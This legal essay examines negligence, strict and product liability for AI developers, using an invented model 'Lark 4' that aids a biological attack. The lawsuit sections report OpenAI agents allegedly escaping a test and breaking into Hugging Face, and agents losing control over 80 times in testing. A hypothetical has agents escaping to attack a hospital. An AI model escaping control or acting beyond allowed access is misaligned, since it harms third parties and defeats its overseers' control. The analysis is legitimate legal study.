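Suppose Larkfield could, for $1 million a year, have biologists check suspicious requests before Lark 4 answers them, and that this would prevent almost every attack. Courts judge care by what a company could foresee, so the relevant loss is the possible catastrophe, not the 60 injuries that occurred. If a catastrophe would cost $10 billion and has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $10 million a year. The checks cost a tenth of that, so omitting them is careless.

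Now suppose the probability could be anywhere from one in a million to one in 1,000. The real range for Lark 4's current filters is much wider.

| Yearly probability | Expected loss per year | Is it careless to omit the $1 million checks? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million (lowest estimate) | $10,000 | No |
| 1 in 32,000 (midpoint on a logarithmic scale) | $316,000 | No |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 million | Break-even |
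| 1 in 6,900 (average, if every order of magnitude is equally likely) | $1.4 million | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 (highest estimate) | $10 million | Yes |

The evidence gap can therefore reverse the answer, and so can the choice of how to summarise the same range. The victim has the better mathematical argument, because an expected loss is an average. But Larkfield can dispute the assumption behind the average, and the victim has the burden of proof.

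She could also argue that $10 billion is far too low. American agencies value a statistical life at more than $10 million, so a pandemic that killed a million people would count as a loss of over $10 trillion. Even at a probability of one in a million a year, the expected loss would be $10 million, ten times the cost of the checks, so the gap would no longer matter for a precaution this cheap.

Uncertainty about the probability of catastrophe still matters when precautions are expensive. If withholding Lark 4 from the public would cost Larkfield $200 million a year, the break-even probability is one in 50,000, well inside the range of estimates. Larkfield would also count the benefits the public would lose, such as faster medical research. If these bring the total cost to $2 billion, the break-even probability rises to one in 5,000. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to stricter rules partly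 because courts can count such benefits, but they are also hard to estimate, which adds a second uncertain number to the calculation.

### Can missing evidence be the breach?

The victim does not have to prove how risky Lark 4 was if she can show that a reasonable developer would have learned more before releasing it. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to an expert's knowledge of their products and expected them to test what they sold. On this reasoning, not knowing about a risk is a weak defense for a company that did not investigate it.

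The Hand formula also applies to tests. Suppose a laboratory trial would cost $20 million, including the cost of delay, and Larkfield thinks there is a 1% chance that Lark 4 is dangerous enough to cause an expected loss of $10 billion a year. If the trial would detect the danger half the time, it would avoid an expected loss of 0.01 × 0.5 × $10 billion = $50 million in the first year. This is more than the trial would cost, so Larkfield should run it. A trial that could not distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one would not reduce the expected loss.

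Larkfield could therefore defend its decision not to wait by showing that waiting would not have helped. Anthropic's experience supports this defence, because its extensive wet-lab trial did not settle the question. But the defence fails if a good test was available, or if other researchers were about to publish one.

The victim must also prove causation, which means showing that the missing test would have led Larkfield to withhold the model or add a safeguard that would have stopped the attacker. If the result would have been inconclusive, skipping the test probably changed nothing. A developer that did not investigate could thus benefit from how hard the question was.

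Courts sometimes shift this burden to the defendant. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a hotel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign the law required in a lifeguard's absence. Nobody saw how they died. California's Supreme Court made the hotel prove that its violation had not caused the deaths, because a lifeguard would also have been a witness. The victim could ask a court to shift the burden in the same way if Larkfield had failed to keep logs that a careful developer would have kept.

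She can avoid the question of what a test would have found by arguing that a reasonable developer limits access to a model until it knows the risk. Larkfield could have done so by releasing Lark 4 only to vetted laboratories. Larkfield's own European framework required this, so the precaution would be hard to dismiss as unrealistic.

### What other developers do

*The T.J. Hooper* shows why industry custom is evidence of reasonable care but not a complete defence. In March 1928, two barges sank in a storm off New Jersey after the tugs' crews, who had no working radios, missed weather warnings that would have sent them to shelter. Most tug companies did not provide radios at the time, but Judge Hand held the tugs' owners liable because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new device.

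If Larkfield's competitors use much better filters, that is strong evidence that Larkfield was careless. The jury may still decide that the whole industry is careless if everyone's filters are equally weak. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 primer by Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, warned developers that failing to follow the industry's leading safety practices may greatly increase their exposure to liability.

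Custom would carry more weight if courts treated AI developers like doctors. In malpractice cases, courts have traditionally let accepted professional practice set the standard of care. Ramakrishnan cites Bryan Choi's article *AI Malpractice* (2024) as a proposal for such a professional standard. According to a review in Jotwell, however, Choi concludes that strict liability is preferable in the near term. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), Choi argues that legal scrutiny should focus on the people who design, test and maintain AI systems and not only on the technology.

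That focus works well when evidence is lacking, because a court can examine what Larkfield's staff did even if nobody can measure Lark 4's risk. A professional standard would work less well, because frontier developers have no settled practice on how much evidence is enough, and courts would have to defer to whatever practice the developers adopted.

### What would SB 53 prove?

California courts presume that a company was careless if it violated a statute, the violation caused the injury, and the statute was meant to protect people like the victim from that kind of injury. To rebut the presumption, the company has the burden of proving that it did what a reasonably careful company would have done. SB 53 itself, however, gives victims no right to sue. In New York, violating a state statute that imposes a specific duty can conclusively establish that a company breached its duty of care.

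The presumption most plausibly applies if Larkfield broke a strict limit in its framework by releasing Lark 4, since obeying the limit would have prevented the attack. Larkfield would object that it wrote the limit itself, whereas the presumption exists for standards set by legislators. Courts usually treat a breach of a company's internal rules only as evidence of carelessness. But SB 53 makes the rules in Larkfield's framework legal duties, so the objection might fail.

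In the example, Larkfield followed its looser framework and violated SB 53 only by calling the risk "negligible" and, perhaps, by reporting the attack late. The late report cannot have caused the attack, which had already happened. The misleading statement helps the victim's case only if she can show that an honest one would have changed events, for instance by leading a customer or an authority to insist on better filters.

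Compliance with a safety statute is evidence of care, but courts rarely treat it as a complete defence, because such statutes usually set a minimum. Compliance with SB 53 is especially weak evidence, because the framework Larkfield followed may itself fall short of reasonable care.

The original SB 813 bill offered developers of certified models a defence, but it is unclear whether the version enacted in September 2026 kept it. If it did not, a certificate would probably have the same effect as compliance with other safety rules, so a jury could consider it and still find the developer negligent. Either way, Larkfield could not use the defence because it has no certificate for Lark 4.

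The documents that frontier laws require could still help a victim. A published framework shows what Larkfield promised, and a lawsuit can force the company to hand over the test results behind its summaries. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that many AI laboratories reveal too little about their safety measures and tests for anyone to establish liability properly after harm occurs. They propose a safety documentation system that draws on nuclear energy, aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare.

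### What if the developer wrote "we cannot rule it out"?

A company has to guard only against risks that a reasonable company would foresee. If Larkfield had published the statement "We cannot rule out a catastrophic risk", it could hardly argue to a jury that nobody could have foreseen a biological attack. The victim could normally use the statement in court, because the rules of evidence let a party rely on its opponent's own statements.

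The sentence proves only that Larkfield knew of a possibility. It gives no probability, so it cannot settle the comparison in the Hand formula, and it does not show that Lark 4 helped this attacker. What Larkfield did next would matter more. If Larkfield installed the best available filters and limited access, the sentence would support its claim to have been careful. But if it released the model with filters that one attacker in ten gets past, the victim could argue that it knowingly risked other people's lives.

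That argument could also expose Larkfield to punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant. California allows them only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, fraud or oppression. Malice includes a wilful and conscious disregard for the safety of others.

Calling the risk "negligible" is no safer. Courts consider what a company should have known, and Larkfield's tests would contradict its statement.

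However, a company that never runs a test has no bad result to hand over. Ramakrishnan sees this as a serious flaw in relying on liability, because society depends on developers to discover and disclose the risks of their own models. The duty to investigate only partly solves this problem, since a victim may never learn which tests a company chose not to run. He concludes that liability alone is in some respects "perverse", and that public institutions or neutral experts must check developers' work before harm occurs.

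### Did the model make the difference?

The victim must show that the attack would probably have failed without Lark 4's help. Suppose this attacker had a one-in-1,000 chance of succeeding without the model. As before, Lark 4 adds *u* to that chance, where *u* is between one in 100,000 and one in 100. If the attack succeeded, the probability that it would otherwise have failed is *u* / (0.001 + *u*). This is about 91% for the highest value of *u* (0.01 / 0.011) and about 1% for the lowest.

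The probability that Lark 4 caused the attack exceeds 50% only if the model more than doubled the attacker's chance of success. Nobody knows whether it did, so a victim who relied only on these figures would lose. But a trial also produces evidence about the particular attacker. If Larkfield's logs show that he failed for six months, asked Lark 4 for help and succeeded a week later, a jury could reasonably infer that he would not have succeeded without the model. The attack would therefore provide some of the missing evidence, but only after people had been hurt.

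Larkfield could reply that the attacker would have used a competitor's model. The jury would have to decide whether a comparable model was available to him and whether he would have got past its safeguards.

The victim must also connect her injury to Larkfield's *carelessness*, not just to its model. This is easy if her complaint is about the weak filters. The current filters let through 100 attackers in 1,000, and the better ones would let through one. If anyone who can get past the better filters can also get past the current ones, the better filters would have had a 99% chance of stopping an attacker who got past the current ones.

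### When someone else commits the crime

Criminal misuse complicates both duty and proximate cause. In older cases, courts often treated a deliberate crime as breaking the causal link between a company's carelessness and the victim's injury. Modern courts are more willing to hold the company liable if the risk of such a crime is what made its conduct careless. For example, a landlord who ignores broken locks may be liable for a burglar's assault on a tenant.

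Courts have been more protective of companies that sell lawful products. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that handgun manufacturers owed no duty to the victims of illegally obtained guns in that case. Similarly, under a *Restatement* comment that Ramakrishnan quotes, car dealers do not have to check whether their customers have valid driving licences.

Ramakrishnan rejects the view that developers should never be liable for misuse, but he also thinks courts may need to limit the duty. A general-purpose model has so many possible uses that its developer can't foresee every crime or easily insure against them all. If Lark 4 taught a beginner to program and he later stole from a crypto wallet, few courts would blame Larkfield.

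The victim of the biological attack has a much stronger case, because Larkfield had tested for this specific misuse and knew that its filters often failed. A court's ruling is still hard to predict, and the RAND primer warns that states may take very different approaches to misuse.

Two cases involve violence by users. The plaintiff in a December 2025 California lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT confirmed a man's delusion that his mother was conspiring to kill him, and that he then killed her. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a school shooting and alleges that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). A Canadian decision would not bind American courts. In both cases, someone can identify the user and read the conversations, which may be harder after a biological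 attack.

### Losses that negligence law ignores

The 60 injured people can claim for their injuries, but a restaurant that closes during the outbreak probably cannot claim its lost income. After a gas leak near Los Angeles forced thousands of people from their homes, local businesses sued for lost earnings. California's Supreme Court rejected their negligence claims in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) because the businesses had suffered no personal injury or property damage.

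This rule makes Larkfield liable for less than the damage it causes. If a catastrophe costs $10 billion and $8 billion of that is lost business, Larkfield may owe only $2 billion. The rule matters even more for cyberattacks, which can stop thousands of companies from trading without damaging anything physical.

Ramakrishnan proposes a duty that would fill part of this gap. Developers would have to take care not to release AI agents whose actions would be intentional torts or crimes if a person had committed them. If an AI sales agent defrauded a consumer, she could then recover her money from a careless developer. The duty would probably not help the restaurant, because a human carried out the attack.

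### The lawsuits over the 2026 break-ins

The attack on Hugging Face has already led to at least two lawsuits. On 29 September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sued OpenAI in San Francisco, according to ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The group wants a court order that bars OpenAI's agents from accessing other companies' systems without permission and requires safer development practices. It claims it had to divert resources to educate regulators and the public, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*, which carries the ABC report. This would be a weak basis for a negligence claim, because the group suffered no injury or property damage. OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit".

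IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November under the Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, not for negligence. The state seeks injunctions, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on the allegations.

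Many of the state's arguments could appear in a negligence case. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. The state also argues that the possible harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, which resembles the Hand formula's comparison. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, that reply would not be a complete defence to negligence.

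Hugging Face would be a more natural plaintiff in negligence, because the agents entered its systems and uploaded malicious files. It could prove causation more easily than a victim of Lark 4, since OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack. A 2025 California statute would bar OpenAI from using the agents' autonomy as a defence. Hugging Face would still have to show property damage or find another basis for recovering its costs, and courts disagree about when interference with data counts as damage.

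It would also have to prove that OpenAI had been careless. Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine" to make this easier. Under it, a jury could find a developer careless without further evidence if its model did something that would be a crime for a human. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it had taken reasonable care. The break-in fits this proposal well. Lark 4's answers are a weaker fit, though a jury might also find a malfunction when a model gives help that its developer trained it to refuse.

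No court has to follow the proposal, but its author has some influence. He and Mark Geistfeld are the reporters who draft the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, according to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*.

Florida's lawsuit of 1 June 2026 against OpenAI and Sam Altman includes negligence among its claims, but it concerns ChatGPT's alleged harms to users rather than catastrophe (PPC Land, 2026). The Florida Attorney General also seeks to hold Altman personally liable for reckless conduct. If that claim succeeded, executives could no longer assume that only the company would pay.

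### Damage larger than the company

Suppose Larkfield's assets and insurance are worth $5 billion, and Lark 4 contributes to a pandemic that causes $10 trillion in damage. Even if the victims win every case, they recover 0.05% of their losses.

The limit also weakens Larkfield's financial incentive to be careful. If the probability is one in 100,000 a year, society's expected loss is $100 million a year, but Larkfield can expect to pay only $50,000. In Noema, Gabriel Weil argues that once damages would bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm could be. Its managers may still be careful because they fear prison, disgrace or the pandemic itself.

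Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes punitive damages as a solution. After a smaller incident that the developer can pay for, a court would impose punitive damages that reflect the much larger catastrophe the same conduct could have caused. Suppose Lark 4 has a one-in-ten chance each year of causing an incident with $50 million in damage. To make Larkfield pay for society's expected loss of $100 million a year, a court would have to add $100 million ÷ 0.1 = $1 billion in punitive damages to each incident.

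Current law makes it difficult to award punitive damages of 20 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that constitutional limits will rarely allow more than nine times. The victim would also have to prove something worse than ordinary carelessness. In his post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges that existing law greatly limits punitive damages and wants to expand them.

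The evidence gap also makes the right amount hard to determine. If the yearly probability of catastrophe is between one in a million and one in 1,000, the right amount is between $100 million and $100 billion. A judge would have to choose a figure in that range, and the highest is 20 times what it would take to bankrupt Larkfield.

The proposal also depends on smaller incidents happening first. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that it can deter large incidents only if they are associated with smaller, more likely ones. A reader in that discussion wanted a policy that would not discourage small, early warnings. A company facing $1 billion in punitive damages does indeed have a strong reason to hide a near miss, so reporting duties would have to accompany the damages.

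Compulsory insurance would apply before any incident. Weil's framework includes insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to a Harvard College event page (February 2026). The expected payout on $5 billion of cover would be between $5,000 and $5 million a year over the same range of probabilities. An insurer that feared the high estimate could set its premium to match, which would give Larkfield a reason to produce evidence that the risk was lower. If no insurer would offer cover, the requirement would keep Lark 4 off the market, much like a rule that makes the developer prove acceptable risk.

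Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about how much to expect from liability. In a Lawfare article with Matthew van der Merwe and Markus Anderljung, Ramakrishnan gave it an important but secondary role until real regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers do not pay for the risks they impose on others. His argument is attractive when evidence about the risk is lacking, because no regulator has to estimate the risk in advance and Larkfield pays if deployment causes harm. But Larkfield can pay only $5 billion, so the argument is weakest for the catastrophes that Larkfield cannot rule out.

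## Can a developer be liable without fault?

A developer can probably be liable without fault in the EU, and possibly in the United States. Under strict liability, a victim doesn't have to prove carelessness, but she still has to show that the developer's model caused her injury. American courts could hold Larkfield strictly liable by treating the release of Lark 4 as an abnormally dangerous activity, or the model as a defective product. In the EU, a new directive on defective products expressly covers software and shifts part of the burden of proof to the manufacturer.

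### Abnormally dangerous activities

A company that blasts rock with dynamite must pay for injuries from flying debris even if it took every reasonable precaution. The same rule applies to someone who keeps a tiger. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* for treating frontier AI in much the same way.

The American Law Institute has published two tests for such activities. Under the second *Restatement* (1977), a judge weighs six factors:

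- how likely the activity is to cause harm;
- how severe the harm would be;
- whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk;
- how common the activity is;
- whether it suits the place where it happens;
- whether its value to the community outweighs its danger.

The third *Restatement* (2010) has only two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. No court appears to have applied either test to a frontier model.

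Strict liability fits most clearly when reasonable care can't remove a risk. In *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to impose strict liability because careful handling could have prevented the leak, so negligence law already gave companies enough reason to prevent it. He explained that strict liability makes more sense when the only way to reduce accidents is to move the activity, do less of it or stop.

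Lark 4 with its current filters resembles the leaking tank car, because better filters exist. Even with better filters, the highest estimate of the risk is one catastrophe in 1,000 years. Someone harmed by the model with those filters would have a weaker negligence claim but a stronger argument for strict liability. Larkfield could reply that limiting the model to vetted laboratories would remove most of the remaining risk, but then it would almost be admitting that the public release was careless.

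*I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (Henson, 2024) treats ignorance as a reason for strict liability, because AI's creators admit they don't know what their technology can do. American courts have sometimes taken missing evidence into account. In *Siegler v. Kuhlman* (1972), Washington's Supreme Court held a petrol haulier strictly liable, partly because an explosion can destroy the evidence a victim needs to prove negligence. The parallel is imperfect because Larkfield's logs would survive a biological attack.

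Ignorance also doesn't show that a risk is "highly significant". Under a comment in the second *Restatement*, a slight probability can be enough if the harm is as great as that of a nuclear explosion. A judge considering Lark 4 with better filters would have to decide whether a possible pandemic is enough when its yearly probability could be one in 1,000 or one in 100 million.

### Does the doctrine fit AI?

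Misuse is the main obstacle to strict liability. An attacker who uses Lark 4 to build a weapon is not taking reasonable care, so Larkfield can argue that the risk would disappear if everyone took reasonable care. Courts have used similar reasoning to protect gun sellers. Ramakrishnan cites an Oregon case, *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), in which the court required the danger to be inherent in the activity rather than arise from improper use. *Section 16.26 Restatement (Second) of Torts § 522* (2016) notes that the second *Restatement* leaves open whether strict liability extends to harm that a third party causes intentionally.

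The doctrine fits much better when AI agents act on their own. If agents escape from a carefully designed test and attack a hospital, no criminal comes between the developer and the harm. A victim would still have to show that such escapes were a highly significant risk despite reasonable care.

Commentators also disagree about whether frontier AI development is in common usage. Weil considers it clear that training and deploying frontier models is not common, because it takes enormous computing resources. But under a comment in the third *Restatement*, an activity can be in common usage even if only one company carries it out, as with power lines, which run to most buildings in a community. Ramakrishnan adds that dangerous capabilities will probably spread to many developers. The answer may depend on whether a judge describes the activity as offering a chatbot, which is common, or as offering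 expert-level help with pathogens behind filters that often fail, which is not.

Courts have rarely extended strict liability to new activities. *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability* (Simons, 2009) sums up the doctrine as "robust rationales, slender doctrines". *Just Strict Liability* predicts that strict liability will make a comeback because of injuries that algorithms cause.

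### Would strict liability be a good rule?

In a manuscript from July 2026, Weil argued that negligence law fails when a model behaves in ways that nobody can yet predict or prevent, because a court can't name a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan disagrees, arguing that releasing the model can itself be careless. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. His argument is convincing when a model is known to be dangerous, but it helps less when evidence about the risk is lacking, because the victim may be unable to prove that the release was unreasonable.

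Ramakrishnan's stronger objection is that developers would pay for all the harm their models cause but receive only part of the benefit. For example, a developer that had to pay whenever someone misused an answer might make its model refuse ordinary questions about safe doses of a medicine. Weil would use subsidies to compensate developers for the benefit they don't receive. But a general subsidy would not remove the developer's reason to block a particular kind of answer.

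Strict liability could also discourage developers from gathering evidence. If Larkfield published Lark 4's weights, victims would find it harder to prove which model an attacker had used, because Larkfield would have no logs. Under negligence law, it would risk a finding that publishing the weights was careless. Ramakrishnan points out that strict liability would lack this deterrent.

### Defective products in American law

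Product liability applies to companies that sell or distribute defective products. A design can be defective if the product is less safe than ordinary consumers expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. The second test is close to negligence, and in many states the victim must also show that a reasonable safer design existed.

California is more favourable to victims. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), its Supreme Court held that once a victim proves that a product's design caused her injury, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits of the design outweigh its risks. The court reasoned that manufacturers have most of the relevant evidence.

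This rule could decide a case over Lark 4. On the earlier figures, better filters cost $5 million a year and a catastrophe does $10 billion in damage, so the filters are worth their cost if they prevent more than one catastrophe every 2,000 years. That break-even rate is well inside the range of risk estimates for the current filters. A victim suing for negligence has to show that the risk is above the break-even rate, whereas California's design test requires Larkfield to show that it is below, which Larkfield can't do. The victim must still prove that the weak filters were a substantial factor in the attack.

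A product can also be defective because it lacks an adequate warning. In California, a manufacturer must warn of risks that were known or knowable from the best scientific knowledge available at the time. Larkfield could warn its customers that Lark 4 might help with biological weapons, but an attacker would ignore the warning and the victims would not see it.

### Are AI systems products?

Courts have traditionally distinguished products from the ideas in them. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product, though it suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be one.

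In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge held that the app was a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She also declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), the ruling extended to AI the approach courts had developed for social media.

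The ruling is limited evidence of how such cases will end, because the judge had to assume the mother's allegations were true. Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury or appeals court will hear the case.

OpenAI faces similar claims over ChatGPT. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued in August 2025. Plaintiffs filed seven more suits on 6 November and others in December, including the one over the man who killed his mother. The Raines allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety tests into a week to release GPT-4o before a competing Google product. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly and that the model had passed. As of December 2026, none of these suits appears to have produced a verdict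 or an appeals court ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product.

Courts disagree about whether software is a product. A Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that Lyft's app was a product, but a California trial court decided in 2023 that social media platforms were not. *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026) describes how courts now apply the terms "product", "defect" and "design choices" to AI. A bill in Congress, the AI LEAD Act, would create a federal right to sue AI developers for product liability.

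### Why chatbot cases say little about catastrophes

Apart from the difficulty of identifying the attacker and his conversations, the cases differ in the alleged defect. A developer can stop a chatbot from encouraging suicide without making it much less useful. There may be no known design of Lark 4 that is safe enough for the public, so the question is whether Larkfield should have released it at all. Victims would also be complaining about information, like the readers of the mushroom book, so they would have to argue that the filters were defective rather than the answers.

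Product liability also leaves out some of the most dangerous situations because, as Ramakrishnan points out, it normally requires a sale or other commercial distribution. It would not cover an attack with stolen weights or harm from a model that Larkfield used only internally, and probably would not cover weights that Larkfield published without a commercial motive. Hugging Face would face the same problem if it sued OpenAI, because the agents that attacked it were in a test.

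Even for a released model, the law's focus on design can leave out the actual mistake. If Larkfield's staff ignored alerts about a suspicious user, the model itself might have no defect, but negligence law would still apply.

### The EU's new directive

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It would cover Lark 4 if Larkfield released it in the EU in February 2027. Lark 3, released in June 2025, would normally remain under the 1985 rules, which did not mention software.

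The new directive defines software as a product. According to its recitals, this covers AI systems and software used through the cloud, so Larkfield could not avoid liability by keeping Lark 4 on its own servers. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

The recitals also exclude information, and Larkfield would argue that a dangerous answer is information. In *KRONE-Verlag* (2021), the Court of Justice held under the old rules that bad health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A victim of Lark 4 would again have to focus on the filters.

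A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), some pacemakers and implanted defibrillators had shown a potential defect. The Court held that every device in the same series could count as defective without proof that the particular device had failed, because people are entitled to expect a very high level of safety from such devices. A court could reason similarly that people are entitled to expect reliable filters on a model with expert knowledge of pathogens, even if nobody knows how much the model would help an attacker.

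Only individuals can claim under the directive. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data, but not property used exclusively for work or data used professionally. The 60 people injured in the invented attack could claim, but a company that lost its computer systems in a cyberattack could not. The old rules let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for identical items at no less than €70 million, but the new directive does not. An attacker's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim if the defect also helped cause the damage.

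### Disclosure and presumptions

The victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. But if she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order Larkfield to disclose relevant evidence, such as its Model Report and the attacker's conversations. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets.

The directive also contains presumptions, which Larkfield can rebut. A court must presume that Lark 4 was defective in any of these cases:

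- Larkfield fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered;
- the victim shows that the product breached mandatory safety requirements meant to protect against the kind of harm she suffered;
- she shows that an obvious malfunction in reasonably foreseeable use caused the damage.

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of the defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage. This could reverse the result of the earlier causation example, where the victim could not prove causation because the probability that the attack would have failed without Lark 4 was anywhere between 1% and 91%. Under the directive, if the victim proves that the attacker got past defective filters and used the answers, Larkfield might have to prove that the attacker would have succeeded without Lark 4, which it could not do with the same figures.

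A further presumption applies when technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the recitals give machine learning as an example. The victim then only has to show that the defect or the causal link is likely. This helps when the evidence exists but is hard to explain, though it helps less when neither side knows the answer, because the victim still needs some basis for calling the defect or the link likely.

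### Could a breach of Article 55 trigger the presumption?

Suppose Larkfield skipped the adversarial tests that Article 55 of the AI Act requires. The victim would argue that these tests are mandatory and protect public health, so the court must presume that Lark 4 was defective.

Larkfield would reply that the directive refers to requirements for the *product*, whereas Article 55 regulates the provider's conduct. A model can be safe even if nobody tested it. This objection is strong for skipped tests and late incident reports. It is weaker for the duty to mitigate systemic risks, because the filters are part of the product. If the filters were plainly inadequate, a court could treat that as both a breach of Article 55 and a failure to meet a safety requirement.

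Another uncertainty is whether Article 55 protects individuals or only society as a whole. The first view is more persuasive, because harm to public health is harm to people. The Court of Justice has not decided either question.

A lack of evidence that the risk is acceptable would not by itself trigger the presumption, since Article 55 doesn't prohibit releasing a model whose risk is unknown. Breaching the Code of Practice would not trigger it either, because the Code is voluntary. A court could still consider the missing evidence or the breach when deciding what safety people were entitled to expect.

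### If science could not have found the defect

Under the development-risk defence, a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The 1985 directive contained an earlier version, which the Court of Justice interpreted in Case C-300/95, *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997).

Britain had based the defence on what producers of similar products "might be expected" to discover. The Commission objected that this let companies escape liability by showing that they had been careful. The Court dismissed the case because British courts could still apply the law correctly, but it held producers to the most advanced knowledge anywhere, not to the industry's usual practice or what the manufacturer knew. However, the knowledge must have been accessible. As an example of inaccessible knowledge, the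 Advocate General, who advises the Court, described research published only in Chinese in a local journal in Manchuria.

The Advocate General also wrote that even one isolated scientific opinion that a product may be dangerous makes the risk foreseeable, and that the defence then fails. On this view, Larkfield could not rely on the defence after writing "We cannot rule out a catastrophic risk".

National courts have disagreed about whether the defence covers known dangers that nobody can detect. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some blood carried the infection, but at first no test could identify the infected bags. The English High Court rejected the defence because the risk itself was known. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had taken a similar approach in 1995 to an exploding mineral water bottle with an undetectable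 crack. But in 1999, an Amsterdam court accepted the defence for blood with an undetectable HIV infection.

Larkfield's position is slightly better than the blood authority's, because the authority knew that some bags were infected, while Larkfield knows only that Lark 4 might be dangerous. The result would depend on which defect the victim proves.

| Alleged defect in Lark 4 | Knowledge at release | Would the defence succeed? |
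|---|---|---|
| One attacker in ten gets past the filters | Larkfield's testers had found the weakness | No |
| The model makes biological attacks much more likely to succeed | Experts suspected this but could not measure it | Probably not, but courts could disagree |
| An entirely new technique defeats the filters | Nobody could have discovered the weakness | Yes, unless it became discoverable while Larkfield still controlled the model |

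In the second case, Larkfield could argue that suspecting a danger is not the same as discovering it. The better view is that the defence protects manufacturers from unexpected dangers, and Larkfield had tested for this one. The last row reflects the new directive, which also takes account of knowledge that emerges while the product is under the manufacturer's control. Larkfield runs Lark 4 on its own servers, so it would have to follow new research for as long as it offered the model.

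### National laws and the withdrawn directive

Under the old rules, Finland and Luxembourg excluded the defence for all products. Spain excluded it for food and medicines, and France for products from the human body. The new directive lets countries keep such exclusions. They can add new ones only for specific categories of products, and only if the exclusions are proportionate and serve the public interest. A country could therefore try to exclude the defence for frontier models.

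Member states had to put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Germany's government approved its bill in December 2025. Countries often miss such deadlines, and it is not yet clear how many met this one. If a country is late, a victim there can't sue Larkfield directly under the directive. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, but they can't rewrite that law.

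The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It would have kept the fault requirement but made it easier for victims to obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and to prove that a breach of duty had influenced an AI system's output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally did so that October. A European company that lost its systems in an AI-assisted cyberattack therefore has to rely on national liability law, which usually requires it to prove fault and causation.
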